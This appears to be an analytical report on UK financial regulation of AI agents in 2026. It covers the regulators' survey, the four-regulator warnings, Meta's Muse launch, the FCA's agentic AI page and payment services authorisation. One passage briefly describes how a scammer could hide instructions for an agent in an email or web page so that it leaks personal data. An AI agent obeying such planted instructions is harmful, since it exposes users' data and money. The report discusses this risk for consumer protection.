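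The suppliers either belong to a small group of very large companies or rely on it. Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This is a share of relationships, not of spending or computing power, so a bank that runs nearly everything on one cloud and a small experiment on another would count twice. In the 2024 survey, cloud was more concentrated than AI models or data. The top three providers had 73% of relationships for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, according to Lewis Silkin (2024).

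Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about the ones they build. Wraight reported that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their own systems but only 24% claimed it for suppliers' systems, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In 2024, 46% of firms already had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which The Stack attributed mainly to third-party models.

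The technology trade body techUK argued in November that British finance does not need to own its technology to be "sovereign", as long as it has capability, control and choice. That seems right about ownership, since few insurers could build a leading AI model and most would gain little from trying. But the survey results cast doubt on whether firms have enough control. A firm that relies on a contract may be able to claim compensation after a supplier's update makes its agent worse, but still be unable to notice the change in time to stop the agent.

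Firms need monitoring to notice problems, but fewer reported it than had AI policies. Of the full-survey firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for leakage. These questions covered AI systems in general, so they don't show that half of all firms with agents left them unmonitored. Some of the unmonitored systems may also matter little. Still, a yearly review that is enough for a tool that summarises meetings would be a poor way to supervise an agent that updates customers' records all day.

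Among the firms, 54% had trouble applying the principles they use to control risk in their own models to suppliers' models, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties provided or influenced. Major constraints on using suppliers' AI included security and resilience, named by 40%, and a lack of transparency, named by 34%. Firms also expected the risks to grow. Critical dependence on third parties was already a high or severe concern for 40%, and 63% expected it to be one in one to three years. For large-scale AI-related cyber attacks, the figures were 57% and 80%.

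The Treasury had already acted on part of this by designating Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, with oversight due to begin on 13 July 2026. The regime deals with whether these companies' services keep running, so it offers little help when a model runs normally but gives bad answers. Financial firms remain responsible for checking the answers themselves.

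### How much weight the figures can bear

Because firms chose whether to answer, the results probably overstate how common AI is. A firm with an AI team has more reason to fill in a long questionnaire than a small mortgage broker that has barely started. A government survey from early 2025, with a different sample, found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which cites both figures, notes that adoption across the economy was more than twice as high in larger firms as in smaller ones. Including real estate firms also explains some of the gap.

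By contrast, the survey could understate autonomy. Firms were reporting to their own supervisors, and a compliance department might hesitate to tell the FCA that it had let agents act autonomously. It might also not know about every agent that staff had set up. The 2% figure is also imprecise, because it represents about two of the 105 firms. Even if the regulators had picked the firms at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 7%. That range still supports the broad finding that such agents were rare. But if the next survey found four firms using them, that would not support a claim in 2028 that their use had doubled.

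The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison with earlier surveys. Tech Monitor reported that the 2024 figure came from 118 firms, so many of the 196 firms in the 2026 survey must have been new. A change in respondents is unlikely to explain the growth in generative AI, which made up 56% of systems in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses, though the two categories differ slightly.

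There is no comparable trend data for agents. The nearest figure from 2024 is that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. This is a share of uses rather than of firms, and it includes systems that are not agents, such as ordinary credit-scoring models.

### The agents that the survey could not count

The survey covered only firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates, as A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* had described in advance. It therefore left out technology companies outside the regulatory perimeter, including those whose chatbots people already consulted about their debts and pensions. This is a serious gap for anyone using the results to judge how close agents were to consumers' money, because some of those companies were about to go further than the banks. Meta's product Muse soon made the issue pressing.

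Banks have much less incentive than technology companies to let agents spend money. A bank that lets an agent send payments saves a little staff time, but it must answer to the FCA if the agent harms customers, and a named manager may be held personally accountable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). A technology company gets a far better product if its agent can complete a purchase instead of stopping at the checkout. If the company is unauthorised, it is also not subject to the SM&CR. Banks' caution is therefore a poor guide to how quickly consumers would get agents that spend money.

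When a customer uses another company's agent to start a payment, the bank may receive it as an instruction from the customer. A bank could therefore have truthfully told the regulators that it had no agents initiating payments while it processed payments that other companies' agents had started.

In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also discussed consumers' agents, and noted that some institutions had begun to restrict third parties' automated access to customer accounts. Firms would need to establish which system had started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority that person or organisation had given it.

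## Four regulators' warnings and the launch of Meta's Muse

Four days after publishing the survey, the FCA joined three other regulators in a statement about personal AI agents, which the survey had left out. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was by then preparing to launch its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. The regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents on 16 November. Meta launched Muse on 24 November, the day the FCA published its own page.

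### The joint statement of 30 October

The four regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the FCA; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; the ICO, which regulates data protection; and Ofcom, which regulates communications. A single agent can concern all four. For example, an agent might read someone's email, find a cheaper phone contract and pay the first bill. The ICO would care about the email, Ofcom about the contract, the CMA about what the customer was told when signing up for the agent, and the FCA possibly about the payment.

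In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 paper meant to encourage debate, the four had emphasised that regulation should enable innovation. Their joint statement of 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), was firmer. It described how the regulators were preparing for wider use of personal agents and how existing law applies to those agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which draws on a report by the trade publication CIO, lists the relevant areas of law: competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security.

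The regulators added that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". A company therefore can't defend itself by saying the agent made the choice. The FCA takes the same position on authorised firms, and the four regulators extended it to every company that offers an agent and to the other three regulators' rules.

It leaves open how much responsibility the deployer had to begin with. An agent might order the wrong pushchair, for example, and the user might approve the order without looking closely. The company behind the agent may have presented the order badly, but the user had a chance to notice the mistake, and the retailer delivered what it was asked for. Existing law would have to divide the blame, though it wasn't written for such cases.

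The regulators also asked developers about identity, authority, commercial interests, accountability and redress. Identity and authority matter most to a business that an agent contacts. An airline needs to know whose agent is asking to change a booking and whether the passenger has allowed it to. Mills had wanted common standards for this, but none existed yet. Commercial interests matter more to the user, who cannot easily tell whether an agent chose a shop because it was cheapest or because the shop has a deal with the agent's maker. Accountability and redress matter once something has gone wrong and the user needs to know who is responsible and how to get the money back.

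### The letter to ministers

The heads of the four regulators wrote again on 16 November, this time to the Chancellor, the ministers in charge of the digital and business departments, and the Minister for AI (DRCF, 2026). The regulators published the letter the same day.

The main complaint was about how companies had behaved before launch. Some had approached the regulators early, but engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a statement quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). The statement names no company. The phrase "across the relevant regulators" would fit a company that had talked properly to one regulator and much less to another.

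KBY Technologies compared two accounts of the letter, by the newsletter Resultsense and the legal publisher LexisNexis. Both report that companies must meet their legal obligations before launch, check whether their service needs authorisation or registration, leave users in control, and avoid weakening the systems their agents connect to. LexisNexis adds that companies must assess product changes against the same requirements and should stay in contact with the regulators after launch.

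The regulators named three risks that companies should deal with:

- fraud and scams
- sharing personal data in ways that users would not expect
- misleading recommendations, decisions or information

The regulators also addressed businesses that make commercial deals with agent providers, mentioning financial services and telecoms firms in particular. They said these businesses should talk to regulators early, and that their obligations to customers continue when those customers act through an agent. A bank that partnered with a technology company would therefore keep all its existing duties. If a customer's agent misread the bank's terms, the bank would still have to ask whether the terms were clear enough and whether it had supported the customer properly.

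Companies in other industries had already taken different approaches to agents they had no deal with. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that Amazon had blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart had let them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines had banned transactions by unauthorised bots. A UK bank has less freedom than a shop to block agents, because some may be acting under payment laws that give customers a right to use other providers.

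The letter created no new rules. Resultsense thought that sending it to ministers so soon after the October statement suggested the regulators expected launches shortly. This was probably right, since Ingham (2026) had reported Meta's plans a week before the letter in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, welcomed the letter but complained that the government had no comparable position. He was concerned about agents that deal with public services for citizens, where a mistake can be much harder to put right than a bad purchase. He argued that if the government waited, large technology companies would set the norms. The same worry applies to finance, though regulators there had started to act.

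### What Muse can do

Meta first launched Muse in September. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's announcement of 8 September, describes an agent that "proactively" helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas, so it doesn't always wait for a request. Meta said in October that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent within six weeks of the launch. Ingham put the figure at 11 million by 9 November. These figures show how fast Meta can distribute an agent through apps that people already have, but not how many of those people let Muse spend money.

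The UK version of Muse is free for adults, with optional paid plans. People can use it on a phone, on the web or inside WhatsApp. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the agent can send emails, book travel, chase a refund and keep working on a long task after the user closes the app. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from everyone else's, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026).

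Meta had signed up well-known British companies for the launch. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) lists Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Argos, Currys, ASOS, JD Sports, easyJet and Trainline, none of which is a bank. Depending on the partner, Muse can use a linked account to find a booking or repeat an order, or it can browse the partner's website.

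At checkout, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. The user must approve each purchase, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Connecting a shop, letting Muse read an inbox and authorising a purchase are three different permissions. The approval step does not determine whether paying this way is legally a regulated service.

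At launch, Muse could not access financial or banking information, according to a Meta spokesperson cited in FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026). The spokesperson said Meta was still talking to regulators so that it could introduce features that use this information in a way that complies with UK law. Even without that access, an agent that can read someone's email may learn a lot about their finances, because many people's inboxes contain bills, payslips and messages from lenders.

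### How much the approval step protects people

Muse works much like Mills's approver level for purchases, because the user signs off each one, but it has far more freedom in the search beforehand. Someone can ask for a birthday present and close the app, and by the time they return Muse may have rejected dozens of options they never saw.

Approval at checkout protects well against some mistakes. If Muse picks the wrong size, orders two of something or chooses a train on the wrong day, a user who reads the summary can stop the purchase. Approval also limits the damage from any one error, because the agent has to get it again before spending more.

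It does much less about the three risks in the regulators' letter. A fake shop that fools the agent may well fool the user too, especially if the user assumes that the agent has checked. A scammer could also hide instructions to the agent in an email or on a web page, a known weakness of AI systems that read untrusted text. The agent might then pass on personal data while it is still searching, before the user has anything to approve. And a user who is shown one biased recommendation could approve it without knowing about the cheaper product that the agent left out.

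Constantin reported that Meta had promised not to use conversations with Muse for advertising. The promise doesn't cover whether Muse prefers shops that have a partnership with Meta, which matters more to someone who has asked it to find the best deal.

People may also stop reading the summaries after several months of correct grocery orders, so the protection will probably be weakest for those who use Muse most.

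### What the CMA and the ICO got from Meta

Meta told the CMA about its UK plans several weeks before the launch. The CMA (2026) said on 24 November that it had pressed Meta to reflect consumers' statutory rights in its terms and conditions, and that Meta had then made them fairer. Talks were continuing. The CMA did not approve the product, and said it would not hesitate to act if it had concerns.

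Radar Digital's headline refers to changes "required" by the CMA, which is stronger than the CMA's own account. Radar Digital also pointed out that the CMA did not say which clauses had changed. That omission is significant because the terms could affect who bears a loss. A clause that made users responsible for everything their agent bought would matter far more than one about how to close an account.

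Only one report describes what the terms now contain. In *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Stenlund (2026) wrote that Meta must provide the service with reasonable care and professional diligence, while making clear that answers can be wrong and tasks may not go as intended. But the Reuters report Stenlund cited for the changes appears to concern a different CMA case, about Meta's terms for publishers and advertisers, so this account may not be reliable.

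The CMA was more specific about what it expects from any company that offers a personal agent. The company must explain the agent's risks and limitations when people sign up. While using the agent, people need to understand the consequences of giving it more access or autonomy, and they must be able to control it easily. The company's marketing has to match both its terms and how the agent behaves. The terms should also not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

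The CMA also encouraged consumers to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and to think about how much autonomy they want to give an agent. It suggested that some people might start slowly. This advice is sensible, but it would be a poor substitute for enforcement. The CMA itself said that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how these products work. The customers who most need to check their settings are also probably the least likely to do so.

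In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), also dated 24 November, chief executive Paul Arnold said the ICO had been clear with Meta before the launch about Meta's duties under data protection law. In particular, Meta had to make sure that users and the wider public could properly understand and control what Muse does with their personal data.

The reference to the wider public is important because an agent that reads one person's inbox also reads messages from friends, colleagues and doctors. These people never agreed to Meta's terms, may not know that an agent is involved, and get little protection from settings that only the user can change.

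Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, under which the ICO can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. This is probably more useful to the ICO than a general promise to cooperate, because it should hear about problems before they become formal complaints, though how much it learns will depend on what Meta reports. The ICO still has its ordinary legal powers if the scheme fails.

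KBY Technologies expected the first real enforcement over personal agents to come from data protection, but the CMA looks at least as likely to act first. It had already found terms it wanted Meta to change and planned to review how Muse works in practice. The DRCF regulators had also set up a form for reporting problems with Muse and other agents.

### Why the FCA could not test Muse

The FCA had less success. Colin Payne, its head of innovation, said that Meta had declined a request to test Muse with the regulator before the UK launch. Stenlund, citing Wired, reported that Payne made the remarks on 24 November at a panel discussion organised by the AI company Whitespace. FintecDaily also reports the refusal but describes the remarks as part of an interview with Wired.

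The FCA had proposed using its test environment, or sandbox, to see how Muse behaves when it carries out tasks for ordinary consumers. It was particularly concerned about payments and wanted to know what could go wrong when agents make purchases and other transactions by themselves. It also saw a risk that people with a limited understanding of the technology would not realise what their instructions could lead to.

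According to Stenlund, Meta replied that its dialogue with the relevant regulators had been constructive and that it intended to continue working with them. In the reported reply, Meta gave no reason for declining the test.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Payne said that such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, and that Meta had told the FCA about its plans only in October. That left three to eight weeks before the launch. A proper test might have delayed the launch, which came three days before Black Friday, at the start of the year's busiest shopping season. Meta could also have argued that millions of people in North America were already using Muse, and that the UK version could not access bank accounts.

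These are fair reasons for not wanting to wait, but weaker reasons for not testing at all. It is mostly Meta that learns from experience in North America, and the FCA would have to rely on whatever Meta chose to share. British consumers also have different payment systems and legal protections. Meta was largely responsible for the short timetable, because it could have approached the FCA at its September launch or earlier.

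Meta broke no rule by declining, since the FCA's testing services are voluntary. The main problem for the regulator is that this leaves it relying on what developers say about their products, which Mills had wanted to change. A bank would think hard before refusing a request from the regulator that supervises it every day. A technology company that does not think it needs authorisation has much less to lose by refusing, so the FCA may find it hardest to test the products it knows least about.

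Meta may have more reason to agree next time. If it wants Muse to connect to bank accounts, it will probably need the FCA's cooperation, and perhaps its permission.

### The morning of 24 November

Politico's story on the launch, *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026), is timestamped 6 am, before the FCA's page went live at about 8 am. The CMA and the ICO published their statements the same day, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, described the three regulators' warnings as coordinated.

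The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) says that the FCA's warning came right after Meta's announcement. That order is correct, but the FCA had created the page the day before, so it was not responding to that morning's news. It had known about Meta's plans since October, however, and the CMA said that all four regulators had been working together in anticipation of such launches. The FCA had most likely been preparing guidance of this kind and timed it for the launch.

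The FCA also had reasons beyond Meta to publish. Clifton called Muse the first AI agent a Big Tech company had launched in the UK, and the CMA expected similar products to follow within months.

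## What the FCA published on 24 November 2026

*Our approach to Agentic AI* is a page in the firms' section of the FCA's website, and the FCA plans to keep updating it. The page belongs to a group on AI. On the group's main page, the FCA repeats that it does not plan extra regulations for AI, and it said it has no such plans for AI agents either.

The FCA addressed the page to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Financial firms already know the regulator well, but a technology provider, which might sell its agent to a bank or offer it directly to consumers, may never have dealt with the FCA. The FCA probably named social media platforms separately because they can offer an agent to millions of people through an app they already use, as Meta did with Muse.

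According to Business Quarter, the FCA's separate guidance for consumers described several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. It encouraged people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong and to think about what information they disclose. Letting an agent act within preset limits resembles Mills's observer level, so the FCA already treats that level as a realistic choice for consumers.

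### What the FCA is worried about

The FCA thinks agents can give more people access to financial tools and information, and support productivity, competition and growth. But it thinks AI can also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026) and make it less clear what protections consumers have for their finances and data.

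The two problems are closely connected. Someone might ask an agent to explain how savings accounts work, then compare investment funds, then buy one. The law treats these requests differently, but because they all happen in one conversation, the user may assume that the protections they would have with a bank or an investment adviser apply throughout. If the company behind the agent is unauthorised, the user may discover only after losing money that they cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

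According to Albu, the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale", rather than only providing information. An agent that misunderstands a product could act on that misunderstanding for thousands of customers in an afternoon, while an employee who makes the same mistake may mislead a few before a colleague notices.

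Companies whose agents do these things must work out which of their activities need authorisation. They must also consider the operational resilience of their own platforms and their commercial partners. For example, if an agent relies on another company to make payments, its developer should know what happens to a half-finished transaction when that company's system fails.

The FCA also expects AI providers whose models answer users but don't act for them to give clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to back these up with operational safeguards. The safeguards are more useful than the disclaimers, because people learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. A disclaimer also cannot turn regulated advice into unregulated information if the rest of the conversation amounts to a recommendation.

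### The legal status of the page

Albu called the page guidance, which is reasonable in everyday use but legally imprecise. The FCA's Handbook contains rules, which bind authorised firms, and formal guidance, which helps firms interpret those rules. The FCA normally has to consult before it makes a rule. Changes to its formal documents also leave a clear record. For example, the FCA's *Enforcement Guide (Amendment) Instrument 2026* (2026), which the Board made in July, sets out each change to that guide over nine pages. The FCA can edit a web page much more easily.

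The page looks most like what the FCA calls supporting materials, such as speeches, case studies of good and bad practice, and generic letters to chief executives. Neither these nor formal guidance is binding. The FCA (2025) states in its Enforcement Guide that if a firm has complied with the rules, it does not matter whether it has also complied with other material. A bank could therefore ignore the page without breaking any rule, provided it met the Consumer Duty and its other obligations.

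It would still be taking a risk, because the FCA can use such material in an enforcement case. Suppose a bank accepts payments ordered by customers' agents without considering whether it should, and customers lose money. The FCA could cite the page as evidence that the bank could have predicted its conduct would fall short, or that the breach was serious. The bank would also find it harder to argue that the FCA was applying standards invented afterwards. Its senior managers would have a similar difficulty, because the FCA considers which regulatory concerns a senior manager knew or should have known about when it decides whether that manager took reasonable steps.

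A firm that follows the page gets some protection. In *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its manual on decisions and penalties, the FCA commits not to act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance, or with other material it has published in support of the Handbook. The material must have been current at the time of the behaviour, so firms would be wise to save a dated copy each time the page changes.

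The protection is limited. Much of the page consists of questions for firms to consider, without answers, which makes it hard to show that a firm acted in line with it. The undertaking doesn't stop customers from suing, and it may be of little use to a technology company that wants to know whether it needs authorisation, because that depends on legislation, not the Handbook.

Most Handbook rules do not apply to an unauthorised company, but the Financial Services and Markets Act does, even if the company has not read the page. The page's main effect is to make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. A company that launched a borrowing agent in December without checking its position would struggle to rely on the defence that it took reasonable precautions.

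### Technology companies and products that change

Stan thought that technology companies got the bluntest passage. The FCA told them that describing a business as a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, and that Parliament sets the boundary. They must assess what their agents actually do. Albu lists the activities that the FCA said may need authorisation:

- payment services
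- financial promotions
- "authorised information services"
- credit broking or intermediation
- financial advice

The third item is presumably a slip for account information services, the legal term for services that gather data from a customer's payment accounts.

The FCA says some products will need authorisation at launch, while others may come to need it as they develop. Applications take time, so a company that wanted its spending tracker to start applying for loans would have to consider whether it needed authorisation while it was still planning the new function.

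The FCA will keep assessing these services, including how they change. This suits agents better than a single check before launch, but it is harder to do for software companies the FCA does not authorise. They can change their products every week, and the FCA does not routinely receive information from them, so it may often learn about a new function at the same time as the public.

### What the FCA can do about unauthorised business

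The FCA said it would use its powers, if needed, against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. Its reasons included protecting consumers from scams and making sure they get support and redress.

| Power | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Tells consumers that a business appears to be unauthorised | The FCA |
| Injunction | Stops the business, or freezes its assets | A court |
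| Restitution | Makes the business pay back its gains or compensate customers | A court, if the business is unauthorised |
| Prosecution | Can lead to a fine or prison | A criminal court |
| Fine for unauthorised payment services | Penalises the business without a trial | The FCA |
| Online interface order | Can change or restrict a website or app | A court |

The FCA can act without a court only by issuing warnings and, in payments, by fining unauthorised providers under the Payment Services Regulations, which also let it prosecute them. To do more than warn about an agent that arranges loans or buys shares, it has to persuade a court. When deciding whether to seek an injunction, it broadly considers whether this would be the most effective way to deal with its concerns.

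Publicity is quicker and may be enough. The FCA keeps a public list of businesses it has warned about. *PS25/5*, its policy statement on the Enforcement Guide and the transparency of investigations, is also aimed at businesses that operate without the authorisation they need. A well-known technology company cannot change its name after a warning, as a scam website can, and its commercial partners would probably ask questions the same day.

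Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, a consumer law, the FCA can ask a court for an online interface order, but it must first notify and coordinate with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which may take over the case. The FCA generally expects to lead on breaches by authorised firms in their regulated activities. If a chatbot company outside the FCA's perimeter misled its users, the CMA might well lead instead. This helps explain why Mills suggested giving the FCA direct powers under that Act.

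### Companies based abroad

UK law can cover a foreign company that carries on regulated business in the UK or sends promotions that can have an effect there, but enforcing it is harder. A UK court can order such a company to stop, but if the company has no staff, property or bank accounts in the country, the FCA may need a foreign court or regulator to help enforce the order. Prosecution is also difficult because the people responsible may never come to the UK.

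This is less of an obstacle with the largest technology companies, which have offices, employees and a lot of revenue in the UK. The FCA would find it much harder to deal with a small overseas developer whose agent British users download from an app store. It could warn the public and ask the store to remove the app, but it might never recover the users' money.

The FCA also has some indirect influence, because an agent that deals with UK finance usually needs to work with a UK bank, lender or payment company. The FCA supervises those firms and can ask what they know about the agents they deal with. Lenders also risk making unenforceable loans. British firms could refuse to work with a foreign developer long before any court hears a case.

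### The help on offer

The FCA directed technology providers to its innovation and pre-application services, where a company can discuss its responsibilities before launch. The regulator's AI Lab helps firms develop and test agentic products. Reuters reported that the sandbox testing service is for firms still experimenting, while live testing is for those ready to bring an AI application to market. According to Charltons Quantum, the Lab also has a new Agentic Academy.

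Outside the Lab, the FCA runs a Regulatory Sandbox, where firms test new ideas in a controlled environment, and Innovation Pathways, which helps firms understand how regulation applies to their plans. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that AI was the most common technology in applications to these two services, featuring in 37% of them, up from 31% in 2025. Of the firms involved, 92% were using the services for the first time, and 64% of the proposed products had a retail element.

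These figures suggest that the FCA is good at attracting newcomers. The 37% covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how many applicants were building agents. The figures also cover only companies that chose to approach the regulator. Meta declined the FCA's request to test Muse, and nothing on the page requires other companies to accept such requests.

The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together financial firms, technology providers and policymakers to look at how agents can fit into the UK market. As of 24 November it had not set a date, but companies could already register their interest. The sprint could be companies' best chance to settle unclear points, because the FCA would hear about actual products before deciding what to add to its page.

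More practical material followed within a week. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and had outlined good and poor practice for firms. The next day, the FCA updated the collection of examples it had first published in October.

### A warning, or a statement of existing law?

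Stan's headline said the FCA was warning builders of AI agents that they may need a licence. Professional Adviser, which is read by financial advisers, also used the word "warning", but its warning was that regulated firms remain responsible. Albu and Business Quarter wrote more neutrally that the FCA had set out expectations, as the FCA itself said in a post on X.

"Warning" fairly describes the passage on technology companies, because the FCA told them that a common assumption was wrong and that it was ready to act. But the word is too strong for the whole page. The FCA also wrote about the benefits of agents, offered to help companies build them, and filed the page under "Growth" as well as "AI". The requirement for authorisation is much older than AI agents, though a reader who saw only the headlines might think the FCA had just introduced a licence for them.

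The accounts by Albu and Business Quarter mention none of the following:

- new rules, or a new type of authorisation for agents
- an exemption for small companies or for products still in testing
- a deadline or a transition period
- a method for deciding when a personalised answer becomes regulated advice
- a decision on the review of the perimeter that Mills proposed

The law already applies, so a deadline would have made little sense and there is no grace period. A company whose agent was arranging loans without the necessary authorisation on 23 November was already breaking the law.

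The lack of a method for identifying advice is a bigger problem, because companies need to know what counts as advice before they design a product. Without one, cautious companies may leave out useful features, and others may launch them and wait for objections.

The perimeter review could provide some answers, if the FCA goes ahead with it.

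## When an agent that pays or reads bank accounts needs authorisation

Payment services come first on the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* govern them, separately from the general prohibition. Schedule 1 lists eight payment services and a set of exclusions. A company that provides one of the eight in the UK as a "regular occupation or business activity" risks committing a crime unless it has the right permission or is covered by an exclusion or exemption.

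The FCA explains how it interprets these rules in *PERG 15 Guidance on the scope of the Payment Services Regulations 2017*. It last updated this chapter in November 2021, before companies offered AI agents like today's, so applying the guidance to them requires some inference.

The FCA thinks a company needs authorisation for a payment service only if the service is a business activity in its own right, and not merely ancillary to another. For example, it would not generally expect a letting agent who handles tenants' rent to need authorisation. A technology company might argue that payment is also ancillary for an agent that mainly does shopping and pays at the end. But the FCA adds that selling a service as part of a package does not necessarily make it ancillary, and the argument looks weak if the company advertises the agent as able to pay. The FCA also excludes people who manage a relative's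 payments under a power of attorney. This exclusion covers only individuals acting in a personal capacity, so a company doing the same job for its customers could not use it.

Five services matter most for AI agents. The capital figures are those *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* set when they were made.

| Service | What the company does | Permission needed | Initial capital if authorised or registered |
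|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | Gives customers consolidated information from payment accounts held elsewhere | Registration, if it provides no other payment service | None |
| Payment initiation | Starts a payment from an account held elsewhere | Full authorisation | €50,000 |
| Money remittance | Receives money only to pass it on | Full authorisation, or registration as a small payment institution | €20,000, or none if small |
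| Issuing payment instruments | Gives the payer a device or procedure for ordering payments | Full authorisation, or registration as a small payment institution | €125,000, or none if small |
| Issuing electronic money | Stores prepaid value that the customer can spend | Permission under the Electronic Money Regulations 2011 | Set separately |

Small payment institutions may handle payments averaging up to €3 million a month. They cannot provide account information or payment initiation services, so a start-up whose agent sends bank transfers cannot use this cheaper route. A bank that already has permission to take deposits needs no separate authorisation for payment services, but it has to check the FCA's notification requirements before it offers account information or payment initiation.

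### Reading a customer's accounts

An account information service is an online service that gives a customer consolidated information about one or more payment accounts at other providers. Examples in the FCA's *PERG 15.3 Payment services* include a dashboard that shows several accounts together, a personalised comparison service, and a service that sends account data to a lender on the customer's instruction.

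The definition covers account information whether the customer gets it in its original form or after processing. A language model that produces the answer "you spent £340 on restaurants last month" is therefore treated much like an app that lists the transactions. The definition also covers information from a single account, provided the company has consolidated it in some way. It does not cover a service that supplies only the customer's name, account number and sort code.

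This service covers only payment accounts. In the FCA's view, these include current accounts, credit cards and flexible savings accounts, but not mortgages, some cash ISAs, or fixed-term deposits that restrict withdrawals. An agent that only checked a mortgage balance would not be providing this service, but one that also read the current account used to pay the mortgage would be.

It is less clear whether an agent needs authorisation to read a balance if it does so only to decide when to move money, and tells the customer nothing. The FCA says the service has to involve giving information to the customer, so the reading alone might not qualify. This is unlikely to help many companies, because most agents would report what they found, and moving the money would need authorisation anyway.

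Registration is easier to get than full authorisation, but a registered provider must still hold professional indemnity insurance under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* and follow some of the conduct rules.

### Starting a payment

A payment initiation service is an online service that, at the customer's request, starts a payment order from a payment account at another provider. The company providing the service sends the order and the customer's bank makes the transfer, so the company never needs to hold the money.

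A bank's own agent does not provide this service when it moves money between a customer's accounts at that bank, because the service only covers accounts held at another provider. The bank must still follow the conduct rules on payments. The agent described earlier that moves idle cash does provide the service if a technology company runs it and it sends money from a current account. This applies even if the money goes into a fixed-term deposit, because the payment starts from a payment account.

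The meaning of "at the customer's request" is less clear for an agent with a lot of autonomy. Suppose someone tells an agent in March to move spare cash whenever it finds a better rate, and it does so in June. The March instruction probably counts as a request for the June payment, because otherwise a company could escape regulation by giving its agent more freedom. A company that argued the opposite would also be admitting that it moved customers' money without being asked. The FCA's guidance does not address this point.

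### Holding the money, or a wallet

Some agents might work only if the company that makes them handles the user's money. If a user sends the company £80 and its agent pays a plumber, the company has probably provided money remittance, which means receiving funds solely to pass on a corresponding amount, without creating a payment account. The FCA says this definition also covers electronic transfers, although money remittance is traditionally a cash business.

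A company could avoid this by buying goods itself and reselling them to the user. The user would then be paying the company for its own goods, so the company may not be providing a payment service. But it would take on a retailer's responsibilities, which many technology companies would not want.

"Digital wallet" can mean two quite different products. One stores card details and passes them on, as in the FCA's example of a mobile app that sends a card number, or a token standing in for it, to a payment company along with the order. The app's provider is not issuing a payment instrument. In the FCA's view, the issuer is whoever agrees with the payer on the procedure the payer uses to instruct it to transfer funds.

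The other kind of wallet holds a balance. If a user loads £200 for an agent to spend at various shops, the wallet company is probably issuing electronic money. Buckingham Capital Consulting, which advises firms on authorisation, likewise says electronic money authorisation may become relevant when a product issues stored value. Authorisation as an ordinary payment institution would not be enough, because the FCA says such a firm can hold a customer's funds only with an order to pay them onward. An instruction such as "buy me some trainers if you see a good pair" does not seem to be such an order.

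An exclusion covers instruments that work only in a limited way, such as a store card for one retailer. The FCA thinks instruments people can use on online marketplaces are unlikely to qualify, so the exclusion would be of little use to a general shopping agent.

### "We only supply the technology"

An AI company that calls itself a technology provider might try to rely on the exclusion for technical service providers in paragraph 2(j) of Schedule 1 to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*. The exclusion covers services that help another business to provide payment services, as long as the supplier never comes "into possession of the funds to be transferred". Examples include information technology, data processing and storage, and "data and entity authentication".

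The exclusion has three limits:

- The company must support payment services. Some other business therefore has to be providing them.
- The company must never possess the money it helps to transfer, even briefly.
- The exclusion does not cover payment initiation or account information services.

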